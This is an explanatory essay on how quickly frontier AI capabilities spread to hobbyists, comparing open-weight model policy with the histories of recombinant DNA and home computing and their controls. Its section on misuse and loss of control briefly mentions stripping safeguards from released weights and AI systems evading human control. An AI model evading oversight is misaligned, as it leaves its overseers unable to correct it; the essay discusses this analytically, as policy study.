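# How Quickly Frontier Capabilities Reach Hobbyists, and What That Means for Controlling AI

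## What does it mean for a frontier capability to reach hobbyists?

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the people who first had it to people with less money, skill or equipment. In artificial intelligence, the first holders are usually a few companies that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a single system. The most capable systems at any given time are called the frontier. Some frontier capabilities later reach hobbyists, who work outside any company, university or state programme, with their own money and no institutional oversight. Governments have reason to care how fast this happens, because many AI safety rules apply to companies and rely on things that only companies have.

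*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one such set of rules, a voluntary American accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), they are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, with control standards and board reviews due in January. A person who has downloaded a model file has no board or auditor, and if a million people have the file, no government has a list of them. Several important developers also did not sign the accord, including those behind GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable models available for download are Chinese,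 including these four.

### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

An AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training on many examples sets the weights, which encode what the model has learned, according to a 2024 report by the NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy. Anyone who has the weights and a large enough computer can run the model.

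A closed model's weights stay on machines that the developer controls, and customers send it requests through an app or a programming interface (API). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, divides access more finely into seven levels, from models that no outsider can use to models whose developers publish weights, data and code without restrictions. Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers keep back the training code and the data.

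The step from API access to downloadable weights matters most for controlling a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order and put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls 18 days later (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic was able to carry out the order within hours, which no company could have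 done for a model whose weights other people had already downloaded.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers. Someone more determined can find a copy elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' computers, so there was no single server to shut down. After release, a developer can publish a corrected version of a model but cannot make anybody install it. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, the developer also permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, decide who has access, and withdraw the model.

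*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional": a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards. When OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025 for further safety testing, its head of research, Aidan Clark, said that "this one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). AISI also counts this permanence as a benefit, because users can build on a model that no provider can alter or retire. Another benefit it lists is that users can run the model without sending data to anyone.

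Even when a model's release can't be reversed, the law is easier to enforce on some models than on others. The NTIA pointed out that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where authorities can identify who should receive a legal demand. Enforcement is much harder when a small model runs on a home computer.

### Measuring a lag

The lag of a capability is the time between its first demonstration and the date on which a stated group can do the same thing:

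lag(X, G) = date when group G can do X − date when anyone first did X

How long a capability takes to spread depends on which group it has to reach. In a hypothetical case, a company demonstrates a system in month 0 that designs a working circuit board from a spoken description. Engineers at a rival reproduce the result in month 4, and the first company starts selling access in month 6. In month 14 another developer publishes an open-weight model that does as well but needs several data-centre processors, which some students can borrow from their university. In month 26 a smaller model manages the same task on a gaming graphics card, and one determined enthusiast gets it running at home. Most amateurs who want such a tool have to wait until month 50, when somebody packages the model as a program that installs with one click.

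| Group (all figures invented) | First member can do it | Most members who want to can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts at rival companies | Month 4 | Month 12 |
| Paying customers | Month 6 | Month 7 |
| Students using university machines | Month 14 | Month 24 |
| Amateurs at home, on their own hardware | Month 26 | Month 50 |

The lag here ranges from 4 to 50 months, depending on what counts as reaching hobbyists. The groups also overlap, since an amateur with a credit card counts as a paying customer from month 6. But that amateur depends on a company that can refuse a request, keep a record of it or close the account. Month 26 matters more for questions about control, because from then on the amateur no longer needs anyone's permission.

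The two columns of the table separate what is possible from what people commonly do. Publishing a model's weights only partly determines what is possible. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes the release of a model from access to it, which also depends on resources and technical skill, so an open-weight model that needs a great deal of computing power may be out of reach for many researchers, let alone for someone at home. Tse and colleagues similarly expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because the largest of these models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and adapt. Their framework is partly the work of Z.ai, which develops open-weight models and so has an interest in that conclusion. The hardware requirement is real, but it becomes less of a barrier as smaller models improve.

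Which column matters more depends on the harm. If a single successful attack would be a catastrophe, the date for the most capable and determined amateur matters more. The later date is a better guide for fraud and fake images, which do their damage through volume.

The start date of the lag is also hard to determine, because a company may keep a new capability private before announcing it. If it does so for six months, a lag counted from the public announcement is six months too short.

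### Using, modifying and creating

Being able to run a model at home is very different from being able to build one, and claims that AI has "reached amateurs" often don't separate the two. Modifying an existing model is somewhere in between. A user can fine-tune a model by training it a little further on additional data, or store its weights as less precise numbers so that it fits on a smaller machine. The NTIA judged that customising a model typically takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training a new one, and expected the difference to keep growing.

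Modification covers harmless adaptation, such as teaching a model a minority language, and also the removal of safeguards, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers much easier when the weights are public. Tse and colleagues observe that once somebody has made a harmful version, it can circulate like any other file. Other people then only need to know how to run the model, not how to alter it, which shortens the time between the first amateur being able to do something and many amateurs doing it.

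Creating the next frontier model costs far more than hobbyists spend. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite a computing cost of at least $4.6 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and reports of up to $100 million for GPT-4 three years later. A hobbyist who downloads an open-weight model relies on a developer that paid to train it, and gets the next one only if a well-funded developer decides to publish again. If all such developers stopped publishing, hobbyists would keep the models they already have but gain new abilities much more slowly. The NTIA similarly concluded that restrictions on weights work best on models that are not yet widely available.

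### A fixed level and a moving frontier

Amateurs can fall further behind the leaders every year and still acquire, one after another, abilities that only the leaders used to have. Pilz and colleagues set out why in a simple model. Let i be the money an actor spends on computation for training, and p the performance of the resulting AI model. Then p = f(i), where f stands for the efficiency of the chips and algorithms of the day. Both improve, so the same spending buys more performance each year:

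f(i) next year > f(i) this year

This has two consequences. The first, which they call the access effect, is that a fixed level of performance gets cheaper. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The second, the performance effect, is that a fixed budget buys a better model, which helps large investors as well. In their illustration, a large investor is the first to reach some "Capability X", followed by a medium-sized company and eventually an individual, by which time the large investor has moved on to something better.

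Leading companies have raised their spending much faster than anyone else, which extends their lead. But latecomers can catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, which leaves the leaders almost no room to improve. The model is conceptual, and Pilz and colleagues drew its curves for illustration rather than fitting them to data. In its basic form, it also assumes that everyone trains their own AI models. That assumption fails when weights are published, because individuals can then use a model without paying to train it.

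In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the same pattern to distinguish two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns whoever has the best systems at the moment, while a fixed-capability target concerns a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, no matter who has it or how old the model is. Her example is export controls on chips, which are useless for preventing someone from putting eight processors in a basement but more realistic for limiting how many organisations can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that a frontier system may need.

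A dangerous ability may become less dangerous if defenders use a more powerful system well, but the existence of that system does not make the ability harmless. Pilz and colleagues think such a defense is plausible in computer security, where defenders could use a stronger model to find flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker ones. They are more doubtful about biology, where even a much better model may not quickly yield a cure for what a weaker one helped design.

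### Misuse and loss of control

AI control here means keeping AI systems and their uses within limits that people have set, though some researchers reserve the term for techniques that keep a possibly hostile model in check. Those limits can fail through misuse, when a person uses a working system to do harm. They can also fail through loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Limits can fail by accident too. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards, something a well-meaning hobbyist could do.

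Diffusion makes misuse worse directly, because the more people who have a dangerous ability, the more likely it is that one of them will use it. Its effect on loss of control is less clear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses the two problems separately. Under open-weight models it covers misuse across borders, and under loss of control it covers what happens inside AI companies, where developers already use AI to automate major parts of safety work and oversight. Toner likewise limits the argument about fixed capabilities to misuse and is less confident that society could adapt to machines more capable than people. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They say they will add it if such evidence appears.

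That is an absence of evidence about models released so far, and Pilz and colleagues give a reason not to rely on it too heavily. They count evading human control among the dangerous capabilities that large investors are likely to encounter first and that later spread. If loss of control is a danger only at the frontier, a few companies could go on containing it however many hobbyists had last year's models. But if the danger begins at some fixed level of ability, everyone who ran a sufficiently capable model would have to contain it, including hobbyists. Which of these is true matters a good deal for safety plans that work only while there are few developers.

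Powerful open-weight models are too recent to show how capabilities spread to hobbyists over decades. Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, and personal computing have longer histories. Both began with well-funded institutions, came under official controls, and eventually reached people working at home. They also differ in a useful way, since an amateur biologist needs living material and laboratory skill, while a computer owner can copy a program in seconds.

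## How long did recombinant DNA take to reach amateurs?

DNA carries a cell's instructions for building proteins, and a gene is a stretch of DNA that usually codes for one protein. Recombinant DNA is DNA that biologists have joined from different sources. They can put it into a bacterium, which copies it each time the cell divides. The resulting colony holds millions of copies of the added gene, so biologists call the method gene cloning. Sometimes the bacteria also make the protein that the gene codes for, which is how drug companies produce human insulin in tanks of bacteria.

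Gene cloning became accessible to students about 13 to 15 years after the first experiment in 1973, but no amateur movement formed until 2008, 35 years after the experiment. The better answer depends largely on whether a pupil in a supervised class counts as an amateur.

### A pause among a few hundred people

Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), cloned DNA in bacteria in March 1973. By October they had also cloned frog DNA, working with John Morrow, a Stanford graduate student. As Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Janet Mertz, a student in the same laboratory as Morrow, might have cloned DNA first. By June 1972 she had joined DNA from a tumour virus to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. But an instructor on a summer course had warned that such bacteria, which live in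 the human gut, might spread a cancer-causing gene, and Mertz destroyed the molecules instead of trying to clone them.

Boyer announced the first cloning result in June 1973, and worried colleagues asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. In July 1974 an academy panel under Paul Berg, who ran the laboratory where Mertz and Morrow worked, published a letter asking biologists to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or that involved genes from animal viruses. Cohen and Boyer also signed the letter.

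A voluntary pause was feasible partly because so few people could do the work. The biologist Roger Brent later estimated that roughly 300 people had done it by 1975, according to *About DIYbio.org*, a history by an association of amateur biologists. About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, so one meeting could include a large share of the people with the skill. They agreed that research should go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment.

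The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the affected American research, turned the Asilomar proposals into guidelines, issued on 23 June 1976. The guidelines sorted experiments by the physical containment they needed, from P1, the least strict, to P4. Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, stressed in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they were not regulations, which carry more legal force. Johnson (1982) explained in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, that at first they bound only researchers with NIH funding. Other federal agencies then applied them to the research they funded, and most companies chose to comply.

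Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 to regulate the research, and none became law. A 1980 bill would have required people outside the guidelines to notify the government of their work, but Congress did not act on it. The federal guidelines would therefore not have covered someone experimenting at home with their own money.

Even scientists bound by the guidelines sometimes broke them. In early 1977 a UCSF researcher trying to clone the insulin gene used material that NIH had not yet certified. The team kept working with the results after discovering the breach, though it eventually destroyed them. Stanford, which had applied for a patent on gene cloning, argued that it could require companies to follow the guidelines as a condition of a licence. Yi finds little evidence that this approach regulated the technology effectively.

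### Cambridge makes the guidelines compulsory

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than NIH. Harvard University planned a P3 laboratory there, some of its biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings in the summer of 1976. On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by four months. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, published that year by a group critical of the research, reports that the moratorium covered only P3 and P4 experiments, while the Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that it covered all recombinant DNA research.

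During those months a review board of residents, including a physician, a clerk and a nun who worked as a nurse, heard arguments from both sides. It recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with some additional restrictions. Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) argues that the city's lasting contribution was to treat recombinant DNA as a matter of urban public health, because American cities already had broad powers to act against local health hazards.

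The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) passed by 9 votes to 0 on 7 February. It applied to all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, whoever paid for them, and made the NIH guidelines compulsory. It also banned the most hazardous class of experiments and set a fine of $200 for each day of violation. The ordinance formally covered hobbyists working at home as well as Harvard's laboratories, but most of its requirements, such as a safety manual, an institutional committee and health monitoring of staff, were written for organisations.

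Companies were easy to bring under such rules. The biotechnology firm Biogen chose Cambridge in 1980, partly because it preferred strict but settled rules to uncertainty in neighbouring towns, and it accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. A company needs construction permits, sewers and investors who expect the laboratory to stay open, so a city has several ways to put pressure on it. Cambridge Day, a local news site, reported in June 2026 that 130 firms hold permits for biological research there, and that nobody knows of a public health crisis, in Cambridge or elsewhere, linked to recombinant DNA research.

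NIH had relaxed most of its guidelines long before amateurs appeared. Many scientists came to think that they had overestimated the risks, and the revised guidelines of January 1979 exempted many experiments that NIH now judged harmless. In July 1981 NIH exempted research with the standard laboratory strain of bacteria, which Johnson says about 80% of studies used. Because amateurs took up a technique that experts already considered mostly safe, the American experience doesn't show whether the strict 1976 guidelines would have held if amateurs had been able to clone genes at the time.

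### Classrooms, community labs and mail order

Schools began to teach the technique in the second half of the 1980s. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where Mertz had received the warning about tumour-virus genes in 1971, began offering practical DNA classes to high-school students in 1988, according to its DNA Learning Center's *High School Field Trips*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pre-Teens Prep for the Gene Age* reported that in 1989 even fifth-graders, who are about ten years old, were cutting DNA there and sorting the fragments, which was much simpler than the experiment Mertz had planned.

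By then several companies, including Carolina Biological Supply, Bio-Rad and Edvotek, sold kits for classroom biotechnology, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Education and Public Outreach Workshop*. Teachers also needed training. Education Week (1991) reported that a state-funded centre in North Carolina had taught as many as 500 teachers to extract DNA and splice genes in simple bacteria.

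Amateurs organised much later, in the same city that had fought over the Harvard laboratory. On 24 May 2008 about 25 people met in the back room of a Cambridge pub to ask whether molecular biology could be a hobby. About half were graduate students, and the rest included software engineers, a few professors and a teenager who came with his father. Mac Cowell, who founded DIYbio.org with Jason Bobe, opened the meeting by asking, "Can DIYbio.org be the Homebrew Computer Club of biology?", referring to a famous club of early computer hobbyists.

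The first community labs, shared laboratories open to the public, followed around 2010. By 2011 Genspace, BioCurious and other groups were sending people to congresses in London and San Francisco to draft codes of ethics. *DIY-Bio*, a later paper on the movement's ethics and economics, gives a count of local groups from the association's website: 35 in the United States and Canada, 26 in Europe and 11 elsewhere.

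These dates are approximate. *Make your own laboratory*, a 2025 comparison of DIY biology spaces, places the movement's origins in the early 2000s, which would make the lag nearer 30 years than 35. Many participants were also not amateurs in the usual sense. According to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, those who do the more sophisticated experiments in community labs tend to be trained biologists.

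The number of trained people had grown many times over long before 2008. Brent estimated that more than 350,000 people had manipulated DNA by 2010, compared with 300 in 1975. If both rough figures are right, the number doubled about every three and a half years. Most of these people were presumably students and professionals. No conference could have represented that many people.

CRISPR, a tool for changing a chosen stretch of DNA inside a living cell, reached the public much faster. Its use for gene editing dates from 2012, and by August 2016 anyone with $130 could order a basic kit to try at home, according to *Genetic engineering*, an opinion column in the student newspaper The Observer. At that price, money was no longer much of an obstacle, but the price doesn't show how many buyers got the kit to work.

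### Dates for 22 techniques

Gene cloning and CRISPR might be unusual, so Jackson, Sumner and colleagues traced the history of 22 techniques in *The Accelerating Pace of the Democratization of Biotechnology* (2019), from protein purification in 1937 to CRISPR in 2012. They worked at the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, and the US Department of Homeland Security funded the study. They chose techniques that molecular biologists now use widely, and searched online for papers, government reports, business histories and university course materials.

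For each technique, they recorded the first demonstration, the first repetition by another laboratory, the first commercial product, the first company to offer the technique as a service and the first university laboratory class. They also rated the skill and money the technique required at each stage as very high, high, medium or low.

"Medium skill" in their scheme means a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and "low skill" means no training beyond secondary-school biology. "Low finance" means that a person can use improvised equipment instead of an established laboratory. The milestones are documented, but the ratings are the researchers' judgements. The table gives the years from invention to each milestone.

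| Milestone | Median of techniques with a date | Gene cloning (1973) | PCR (1985) | CRISPR (2012) | Forecast for a technique new in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial product | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Medium skill | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.2 |
| University laboratory class | 12 | 13 | 6 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Available as a paid service | 16 | 23 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Low skill | 13 | 13 | 6 | 4 | 3.3 |
| Low finance | 12 | 15 | 3 | 4 | 3.0 |

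Other professional laboratories repeated more than three-quarters of the techniques within a year, and all of them within four. The techniques took much longer to reach people with little training or money. Gene cloning took only two years to get from its inventors to someone with a bachelor's degree, but another eleven to reach someone with school-level biology.

In *Democratizing biotechnology requires more than availability*, Beumer (2021) objected to the study's use of the word "democratization". Beumer argued that democratizing a technology means giving the public a say in how scientists develop and govern it, not just spreading it faster. Jackson and colleagues replied that they had meant only availability to people with limited resources and training.

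Their forecast comes from fitting an exponential curve to the dates:

ln(lag) = a − b × year of invention

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the data. Under this formula, the lag shrinks by the same percentage every year. The fitted low-skill lag is 4.3 years for a technique invented in 2020 and 3.3 years for one invented in 2030, a fall of roughly a quarter. The low-finance lag falls from 3.9 years to 3.0. The year of invention accounts for 63% of the variation in the logarithm of the low-skill lag and 53% of the variation in the logarithm of the low-finance lag.

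### Is biotechnology really spreading faster?

A trend like this can appear even when nothing has sped up. Suppose techniques had always taken anywhere from 0 to 20 years to reach amateurs, with every lag equally likely, so that the average was 10 years. A researcher looking in 2019 at techniques from 2012 would find dates only for those that had reached amateurs within seven years, and their lags would average about three and a half years.

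Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that they included only techniques that spread and, among recent ones, only those that spread fairly quickly. They consider this a minor limitation because the trend holds across the whole period they studied.

The study's own table allows a better check. We can test whether each technique came to require only low skill within a fixed number of years, leaving out any technique that wasn't yet that old. TALEN, a gene-editing method from 2010, and CRISPR were both less than ten years old when the study came out. Excluding them leaves 20 techniques.

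| Year of invention | Techniques | Low skill within 10 years | Low skill within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1937–1963 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1969–1991 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| 1994–2001 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

None of the six oldest techniques reached low skill within ten years, compared with four of the five from 1994 to 2001. Having had less time to observe recent techniques therefore can't explain all of the acceleration.

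The researchers' choice of sample is harder to correct for. They picked techniques that were in wide use when they did the study. A method from 1948 had about 70 years to come into wide use, but one from 1998 had only about 20. If some methods from the 1990s are still confined to specialists and will spread in the 2030s, they are missing from the table, which makes the recent group look faster than it was.

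Patchy records could exaggerate the trend too. Jackson and colleagues note that missing evidence makes them date a milestone too late, and conclude that their forecasts probably predict too slow a spread. But an online search is more likely to miss a university class from 1955 than one from 2005. If so, the errors lengthen the old lags more than the recent ones and make the curve too steep.

The forecast for 2030 depends most on recent techniques, for which there is very little evidence. Only three of the 22 techniques date from after 2000, and only CRISPR has a low-skill date. The researchers found none for the other two, TALEN and zinc-finger nucleases (a gene-editing method from 2001), so the low-skill curve omits both. That curve implies a lag of about seven years for a technique invented in 2001, but zinc-finger nucleases were 18 years old when the study appeared and still had no low-skill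 date. CRISPR is easier to use and may have removed any reason to teach the older methods to beginners, but an easier method could also displace a new technique in 2030 before beginners learn it.

So the limitation has little effect on the claim that biotechnologies have spread faster since the 1970s than before, but it matters for the forecast. Three to three and a half years is a reasonable guess for a technique that succeeds as CRISPR did. It is too short for new techniques in general, because many never reach amateurs.

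### Students and hobbyists

For gene cloning, the study's figures of 13 and 15 years correspond to 1986 and 1988. These dates fit well with the first classroom kits and the opening of the Cold Spring Harbor classes, partly because the researchers counted teaching as evidence that people with few resources could use a technique. For 11 of the 17 techniques with a low-skill date, including gene cloning, that date is the year of the first university laboratory class the researchers found.

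A student in such a class has a teacher, a tested exercise and equipment that somebody else paid for. The school can also refuse to run an experiment. Hobbyists have neither this help nor this supervision, so the 1980s dates show when a beginner could clone genes under guidance, which is much easier than doing it alone.

The figure of 35 years is probably too long, because it counts to the first meeting of an organised group, and somebody may well have cloned a gene at home in the 1990s without leaving a record. The first capable amateur probably appeared between the late 1980s and 2008, and the sources do not allow a closer estimate.

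Amateurs may also have had little reason to try recombinant DNA before other people shared their interest. *Make your own laboratory* attributes the rise of DIY biology to cheaper biotechnology, simpler procedures and the open sharing of knowledge. When CRISPR arrived in 2012, most of that was in place, and there were community labs and hobbyists who wanted to try it. CRISPR therefore reached amateurs in about four years, compared with 35 for recombinant DNA.

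## How long did computing take to reach homes, and did controls on it last?

Computing took about 30 years to reach homes counting from the first electronic computers, but a little over three years counting from the first commercial microprocessor. Both counts end in January 1975, when the magazine Popular Electronics put a build-it-yourself computer, the Altair 8800, on its cover. Home machines took 18 or 19 years to match the Cray-1, a supercomputer from 1976.

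The US government tried to slow the spread of fast computers and strong encryption software to other countries. It had to keep raising its limit on computer speed, and it gave up most of its encryption controls in 2000.

### Three starting points

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress, names Britain's Colossus and the American ENIAC as the first two electronic digital computers. Both came out of the Second World War. Colossus, which helped to break German codes, was running by about the end of 1943, and ENIAC by the end of 1945. The Altair came 31 years after Colossus and 29 years after ENIAC.

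For most of that time a processor filled at least one cabinet. In November 1971 Intel began selling the 4004, the first commercial microprocessor, which put a whole processor on one chip. The Altair came out 38 months later and used Intel's 8080, a chip less than a year old.

Amateurs waited 30 years for any electronic computer of their own, but that includes the wait for an invention that nobody could have scheduled. Once that invention existed, they took three years to act. The three-year figure is a better guide to a technology whose cheap components are already on sale.

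Neither figure shows how long a given level of performance took to reach homes. Roy Longbottom, who tested large computers for the British government, later ran the same kinds of test on PCs. His *Cray 1 Supercomputer Performance Comparisons With Home Computers Phones and Tablets* gives speeds in MFLOPS, or millions of arithmetic operations per second on numbers with a decimal point.

| Benchmark (MFLOPS) | Cray-1 | PC with 100 MHz Pentium, 1994 | PC with 200 MHz Pentium Pro, 1995 |
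|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore Loops, average | 11.9 | 12 | 34 |
| Livermore Loops, fastest loop | 82.1 | 34 | 121 |
| Linpack | 27 | 12 | 49 |
| Whetstone | 6 (estimate) | 16 | 41 |

The 1994 Pentium was the first PC to match the Cray-1's average speed on the Livermore Loops, a set of 24 short calculations from an American nuclear weapons laboratory. That was 18 years after the Cray-1's first delivery in 1976. On Linpack, which solves systems of equations, the lag was 19 years. Longbottom dates the Cray-1 to 1978, which would shorten both lags by two years.

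The Cray-1 did best on programs that repeat one operation over a long list of numbers, so the 1994 PC was still much slower on the loops that suited the Cray. The Cray cost $7 million in 1978, while a well-off household could afford a Pentium PC. Buyers with only about $70 had to wait until 2012 for the Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer that averaged 4.6 times the Cray's speed on the Livermore Loops.

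### What hobbyists added

The Altair cost about $400 as a kit, which its owner had to solder together. It had no keyboard or screen, so the owner entered programs by flipping switches and read the results from a row of lights. It came with 256 bytes of memory, enough for a few lines of text.

In March 1975 about 30 people met in a garage in Menlo Park, California, to talk about such machines, and the group became the Homebrew Computer Club. Like the DIY biologists who later took the club as their model, many members were professionals who pursued the hobby in their spare time. Steve Wozniak, for instance, designed calculators at Hewlett-Packard. Members brought their machines to meetings, shared circuit diagrams and helped each other with repairs. Wozniak gave away the plans for the computer that Apple later sold as the Apple I.

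Club members shared software just as freely, including software they didn't have permission to share. Bill Gates and Paul Allen had written a version of the programming language BASIC for the Altair, and members copied the paper tape that held it. In February 1976 Gates published an open letter accusing hobbyists of theft. Other programmers wrote small versions of BASIC and published the code for anyone to use. Even then, copying a program cost almost nothing, though building another computer still meant buying the parts.

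Intel developed the microprocessor for a Japanese calculator company. Hobbyists then showed that people would buy a computer for themselves, and they wrote programs and designed add-ons that made one worth having. In 1977 Apple, Commodore and Tandy began selling finished machines with a keyboard and built-in BASIC. Tandy sold its TRS-80 for about $600 with a screen at Radio Shack, its chain of electronics shops.

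Personal computers went from a kit for enthusiasts to a product for anyone with $600 in two years, but most households waited much longer to get one. The Census Bureau found that about 8% of American households had a computer in 1984 and 51% in 2000. Computers therefore reached a majority of homes about 55 years after ENIAC.

### Limits on exported computers

The American controls restricted sales of computers abroad, at first to the Soviet bloc, but did not stop Americans from buying them. From 1949 the United States and its allies agreed on lists of banned technology through a committee called CoCom. The lists grew over time, as Lind and Mastanduno (2025) describe in *Hard Then, Harder Now*. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States pressed its partners to tighten restrictions even on personal computers with common commercial uses.

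By the 1990s the rules on computers depended on a single number, the machine's rating in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculated the rating from the computer's design instead of timing the machine on real programs. Adding processors raised the rating almost in proportion, so a computer with four chips rated at 6,100 MTOPS each was rated at about 24,000 MTOPS.

In 1992 the Commerce Department defined a high-performance computer as one above 195 MTOPS, and exporting one required a licence. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while sales to countries such as Iran and Libya were practically forbidden. Most of the argument was about the roughly 50 countries in between, including China, Russia, India and Israel. The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in those countries, except in the first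 two rows, which give the earlier general definition.

| Date announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | What ordinary machines could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Most PCs exceeded this by late 1997 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Pentium III desktop: about 1,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Fastest mass-market chip: 3,000–4,000 |
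| January 2001 | 85,000 | |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | New desktops in 2004: 6,000–12,000 |

Most of the limits come from McLoughlin and Fergusson. The desktop figure for 1999 is from the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group.

Between 1996 and 2002 the limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. That is faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chip performance doubles every 18 months. Home computers overtook the 1992 limit, but afterwards the limit stayed well above the performance of any home computer. Officials were now trying to keep it above the performance of business servers, which combined several mass-market chips in one machine.

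The Bureau of Export Administration, which ran the controls for the Commerce Department, explained its reasoning to Congress in late 1997, concluding that "we cannot control the uncontrollable." Companies in Taiwan, Korea and China made PCs by the thousands, so an American export ban would have had little effect. The bureau expected that within a year or two the 2,000 MTOPS limit that then applied to military buyers might cover video games.

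Congress was less willing to loosen the controls. A law passed in November 1997 required the president to justify each increase in a written report, and new thresholds for notifying the government of a sale could not take effect for six months. Computers improved too quickly for this process. A US regulation published in October (Federal Register, 2000) called 28,000 MTOPS "a realistic and enforceable control level". The matching notification threshold took effect in February 2001, a month after President Clinton raised the licensing limit to 85,000 MTOPS. Clinton said at the time that he favoured ending the controls, but the law required him to keep them.

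### What the auditors found

Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), examined the system several times between 1998 and 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called it "ineffective", mainly because it rated each machine separately, and anyone could link many computers below the limit into a cluster. An advisory committee had reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit the president set in August 2000. One Indian computing centre on the American list of buyers suspected of weapons work advertised its own cluster design.

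The auditors also rejected MTOPS itself. The rating depended heavily on a chip's clock speed and ignored how fast data moved between the processor and memory. In 1997, a group of government, industry and academic specialists had found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

GAO complained that nobody had assessed what the country was giving up, though it did not conclude that the government should simply drop the controls. An earlier study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed 172 military uses that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and the president's report discussed only 22 of them. GAO wanted the Defense Department to work out what countermeasures the United States needed now that potential adversaries could get such computing power. The department replied that the government was already studying similar questions, but gave the auditors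 no evidence of it.

The government raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS based on a forecast that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would soon be widely available. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) criticised the analysis behind that decision. IT World Canada reported that only one of the ten companies GAO surveyed had such a machine. In this case, the government loosened its limit before the servers were widely available.

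The controls lasted, but their limits kept changing. In February 2006, President Bush replaced MTOPS in the notification rules with a threshold of 0.75 "weighted teraflops", which counts trillions of operations per second, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006). In Toner's terms, the government had stopped trying to contain a fixed capability and was controlling a moving frontier, as it does with today's exports of AI chips.

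### What the computer limits bought

An export limit can delay foreign buyers only until they can get the same performance without a licence. The 195 MTOPS limit of 1992 delayed them by at most about five years, because most PCs were faster by late 1997. Single desktops took about eight years to pass the 7,000 MTOPS limit of 1996, but clusters passed it within three and a half years. The actual delays may have been shorter, since buyers could also smuggle a machine or find a non-American supplier.

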